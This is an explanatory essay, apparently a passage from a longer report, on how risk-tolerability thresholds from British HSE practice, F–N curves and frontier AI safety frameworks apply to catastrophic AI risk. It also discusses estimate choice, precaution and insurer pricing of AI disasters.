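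A *tolerability threshold* is a level of risk above which an activity must be changed or stopped. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangerous workplaces, uses two such thresholds to divide risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) calls a risk in the top region unacceptable whatever the activity's benefits, apart from exceptional cases. People generally regard risks in the bottom region as trivial. A risk in the middle region is tolerable only if the people responsible have made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

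The upper limit on a person's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public. The risk in most industries is far below these limits. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work.

ALARP requires a company to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered sites with dangerous chemicals and valued a prevented death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that companies with risks near the upper limit should pay up to ten times as much. By that standard, a company responsible for both P and Q would have to buy both measures.

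A limit on each person's risk of death doesn't distinguish a thousand separate deaths from one accident that kills a thousand people. For large accidents, regulators use an *F–N curve*, which shows the frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least N people. Both axes are usually logarithmic, and the limit is a line that slopes downwards. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if the slope is −1, and a hundred times rarer if it is −2.

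Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report how widely these limits differ. For accidents with 1,000 deaths, British limits for transporting dangerous substances treat 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The Swiss figures for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear limit has a slope of −2. The table extends the British limit with a slope of −1 and the Dutch limit with its own formula, far beyond the accidents their authors had in mind:

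| Deaths | British transport limit (yearly) | Dutch nuclear limit (yearly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10^15 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10^21 |

The British line allows 0.1 expected deaths a year for accidents of every size, whereas the Dutch line allows fewer as accidents get larger. After researchers questioned giving large accidents this extra weight, HSE moved away from it in its chemical guidance and preferred to use expected deaths.

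If P's and Q's probabilities are yearly, P exceeds the British limit by a factor of a million and Q by a factor of 10,000. Both risks therefore need to be reduced, but the limit doesn't determine which should come first, so an agency with too little money for both still has to compare costs.

### Is a 10% chance in five years "intolerable"?

Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, said of the Delphi survey's five-year estimates that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be considered intolerable in nuclear power or aviation (MIT Sloan, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, 2026).

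Spread evenly, 10% in five years is about 2.1% a year, or 1 in 48. The comparison below assumes that the catastrophe kills a million people and that everyone in the world is equally exposed:

| Limit | Highest yearly risk allowed | AI risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| British transport, 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 48 | About 210 times too high |
| The same line at a million deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 48 | About 210,000 times too high |
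| HSE, death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 380,000 | Within the limit by a factor of 38 |

Thompson is clearly right if the limit is for accidents with many deaths. Even if the experts overestimated the chance a hundredfold, it would still exceed the limit for an accident that killed only 1,000 people. Those limits usually apply to one site or activity, whereas the survey covers all AI. But if regulators divided the risk equally among 1,000 AI systems, each system's share would still be about 200 times the limit for a million deaths.

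The individual limit gives the opposite result because a million deaths are only 1 in 8,000 of the world's population. It is lenient even for extinction, where each person's risk equals the probability of the event. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, or about 1 in 20,000 a year, is within the limit for members of the public, but the AI experts' 3%, or about 1 in 2,600 a year, exceeds it. A limit designed to protect a factory's neighbours is a poor guide to what risk of human extinction is acceptable. HSE believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are.

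The death toll matters as much as the 10%. Under an American aviation standard, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If the world's 100,000 daily flights last two hours each, an industry that just meets this standard has a 31% chance of at least one such failure in five years. Aviation therefore tolerates more than a 10% chance of a disaster, but that disaster would kill hundreds of people rather than a million.

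Limits on deaths also don't apply to the survey's purely financial catastrophes. And Britain didn't always enforce its limits for large accidents. In its chemical guidance, HSE called the top region for group risk "uncomfortably high", but said its policy was not to force companies to reduce risks that were too high only by this measure. Companies were to make affordable improvements voluntarily.

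### Proposed limits for AI

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe AI risks would be intolerable. The companies could define these thresholds by what a model can do or by how much risk it creates. Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with a limit on risk, using it to choose capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds, because developers can test a model's abilities more reliably than they can estimate risk.

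Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance that someone uses a model to carry out a certain kind of attack. If 100 people a year try and the safeguards stop 99 of them, the remaining person can have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding with the model's help. If the safeguards stop only 90, the limit for each of the remaining ten is 1 in a million. The developer would set its capability threshold at the point where its model gives them that chance, so the threshold depends on the safeguards as well as the model.

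The regulator also has to specify what the limit covers. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, close to their sum of 90. Applying the new limit to each hazard separately would have allowed three times as much total risk. The period matters too, since a limit on harm within 12 months might not cover a weapon that takes several years to build.

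Another loophole arises if a company counts only the risk it adds to what rivals' models would cause anyway. The company can then justify a dangerous release by predicting that its rivals will be reckless, and those rivals can do the same.

Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions but not determine them while the estimates are so poor. Crossing a limit could require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to do more tests. They worry that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates, and suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, which would make it harder for any one assessor to aim for a particular overall estimate. But if a limit only informs decisions, a company can explain away an unwelcome result by calling the estimate unreliable.

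*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says such limits should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. Developers are still far from meeting this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance fully in numbers. The framework defined severe harm but gave no probability for any specific risk.

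Britain had a similar argument over nuclear power. Many experts thought the figures were too uncertain, or too hard for the public to understand, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) decided that people should have an accurate account of the risks.

### Which number has to pass

A limit is incomplete until the regulator says which estimate to compare with it. Gasiola and colleagues point out that an assessor can err on the side of caution by using the upper bound of a probability, or avoid unnecessary regulation by using the lower bound. The choice decides the result for risk B, the pandemic designed with AI, if the limit is 1 in 1,000 over five years:

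| Estimate of B's probability | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 90% range | 1 in 200,000 | Passes |
| Median | 1 in 6,300 | Passes |
| Mean | 1 in 700 | Fails |
| Upper end of the 90% range | 1 in 200 | Fails |

All four figures describe the same beliefs. A company that may choose among them after seeing the result will choose one that passes.

The rule also affects how much testing a company does. Gasiola and colleagues warn that a provider could estimate a harm's probability as zero because it has never observed the harm, which gives it a reason to collect little data. If the upper bound must be below the limit, the company has to test more to get permission. By the rule of three, 100 tests without the harm leave an upper bound of about 3%, and 10,000 such tests lower it to 0.03%.

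The main objection to upper bounds is that they can exaggerate a risk enormously. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the upper bound for each is ten times its best estimate. Multiplying the three upper bounds gives a figure 1,000 times the product of the best estimates. If each step has a 5% chance of being above its bound, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are above their bounds is 1 in 8,000. An assessor should therefore calculate one bound for the whole chain instead of multiplying the bounds for each step. HSE warns that decisions based on worst cases can cause needless alarm and disproportionate costs.

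A regulator can sensibly rank risks by the mean, which gives the expected loss, and decide whether a risk exceeds a limit by using an upper bound, which provides a margin of safety. Koessler and colleagues would make that margin larger for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would help readers see how much the estimates depend on the interpretation. The regulator would still have to say in advance which interpretation it will use for its decision.

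### Precaution when the probability is unknown

EU law uses the *precautionary principle* to justify preventive action while the science is uncertain. HSE says precaution may require regulators to focus more on the consequences of a hazard than on its likelihood. Precaution is most reasonable when a mistake would be irreversible. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies of a model once it has published the files. It therefore has more reason to wait for evidence before publishing them.

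It is hard to decide how much evidence is enough because, as Price concedes, anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to block a project. Koessler and colleagues think companies may set their thresholds too strictly if they ask only whether a model could cause large-scale harm, and not how likely that is. Unnecessary restrictions can also lead to deaths, for instance by delaying a medicine.

Regulators can take precautions in response to public alarm as well as evidence. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began requiring licences for companies that provide certain adventure activities. The historical risk of death was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for activities that could endanger many people, such as making explosives or running nuclear plants. HSE defends the decision on the grounds that the public expected very high standards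 of those who look after young people. That may be a good reason to require a licence, but the same approach could give little protection against a danger that has received no public attention.

### Measures that do well in many models

An agency that can't agree on one model of a risk can look for a measure that does reasonably well under all the models it is considering. Suppose it could spend $1 billion on P's measure, on the ten measures against risks like Q, or on preparing hospitals for many kinds of emergencies. The table shows how many deaths each option would avert under three models of P. In the last model, P would come about in a way that its measure can't stop.

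| Measure | P is 1 in 10,000 | P is 1 in 1,000 | P's measure doesn't work | Largest shortfall from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P's measure | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Ten measures like Q's | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Hospital preparation | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,500 | 2,000 |

Hospital preparation falls at most 2,000 deaths short of the best choice in every column, though it is never the best itself. Someone who minimises the largest shortfall would choose it without estimating how likely each model is. This method suits a government whose advisers disagree about AI but can agree on what each measure would do if a given model were right.

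Leaving out the probabilities, however, means that an implausible model can change the choice. Suppose one adviser adds a fourth model, in which P's measure averts 50,000 deaths, hospital preparation 8,000 and the measures like Q's 5,000. Hospital preparation now has a largest shortfall of 42,000, while the largest shortfall for P's measure is still 5,000. P's measure becomes the best choice, even if everyone thinks the new model is almost certainly wrong. Whoever decides which models to include can therefore decide the outcome, so the agency needs at least a rough judgement of which models are credible.

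### Asking insurers to price AI disasters

*We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government ask insurers each year what an imagined AI catastrophe would cost. The proposal is based on the Treasury's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, whose exercise about an imagined radioactive bomb in Atlanta also inspired *Dark Speculation*. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Insurers estimate property damage, business losses and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each have to pay.

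The programme has run 11 such exercises. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. An estimated 700 or more took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise by the insurance market Lloyd's. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version would be worth the money if it improved even one large spending decision.

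The main objection is that insurers would estimate only the loss and not its probability, as in the Atlanta exercise. In one exercise, an attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. The expected loss is then more than $2.4 billion a year if the yearly probability is 1 in 100, and more than $24 million if it is 1 in 10,000. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears, as argued in *Dark Speculation*, but an insurer who must take the scenario as given cannot call it implausible.

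Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters could be global and trigger one another, which would make them much harder to price than a bomb in one city. But they argue that a biological weapon or cyberattack does similar damage whether or not AI was involved, so insurers already have relevant experience. They also note that people considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001, yet it now has a thriving insurance market. This is encouraging for moderately large disasters, but less relevant to one that kills a billion people, which would probably destroy the insurers too.

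Pricing a risk also doesn't make anyone safer by itself. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American policy institute CSIS, observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers still couldn't verify their customers' security and so couldn't control the risk. CSIS would begin with a national database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's reporting system. The database could supply some of the missing data on how often harms occur, at least for smaller harms.

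The Treasury could make its exercise more useful for ranking measures by asking insurers to price each scenario twice, with and without a safeguard. Suppose they estimate that backup systems would reduce the loss from an AI-driven cyberattack from $50 billion to $30 billion. If the backups cost $100 million a year, they pay for themselves when the yearly chance of such an attack is above 1 in 200. Officials would then only have to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure.
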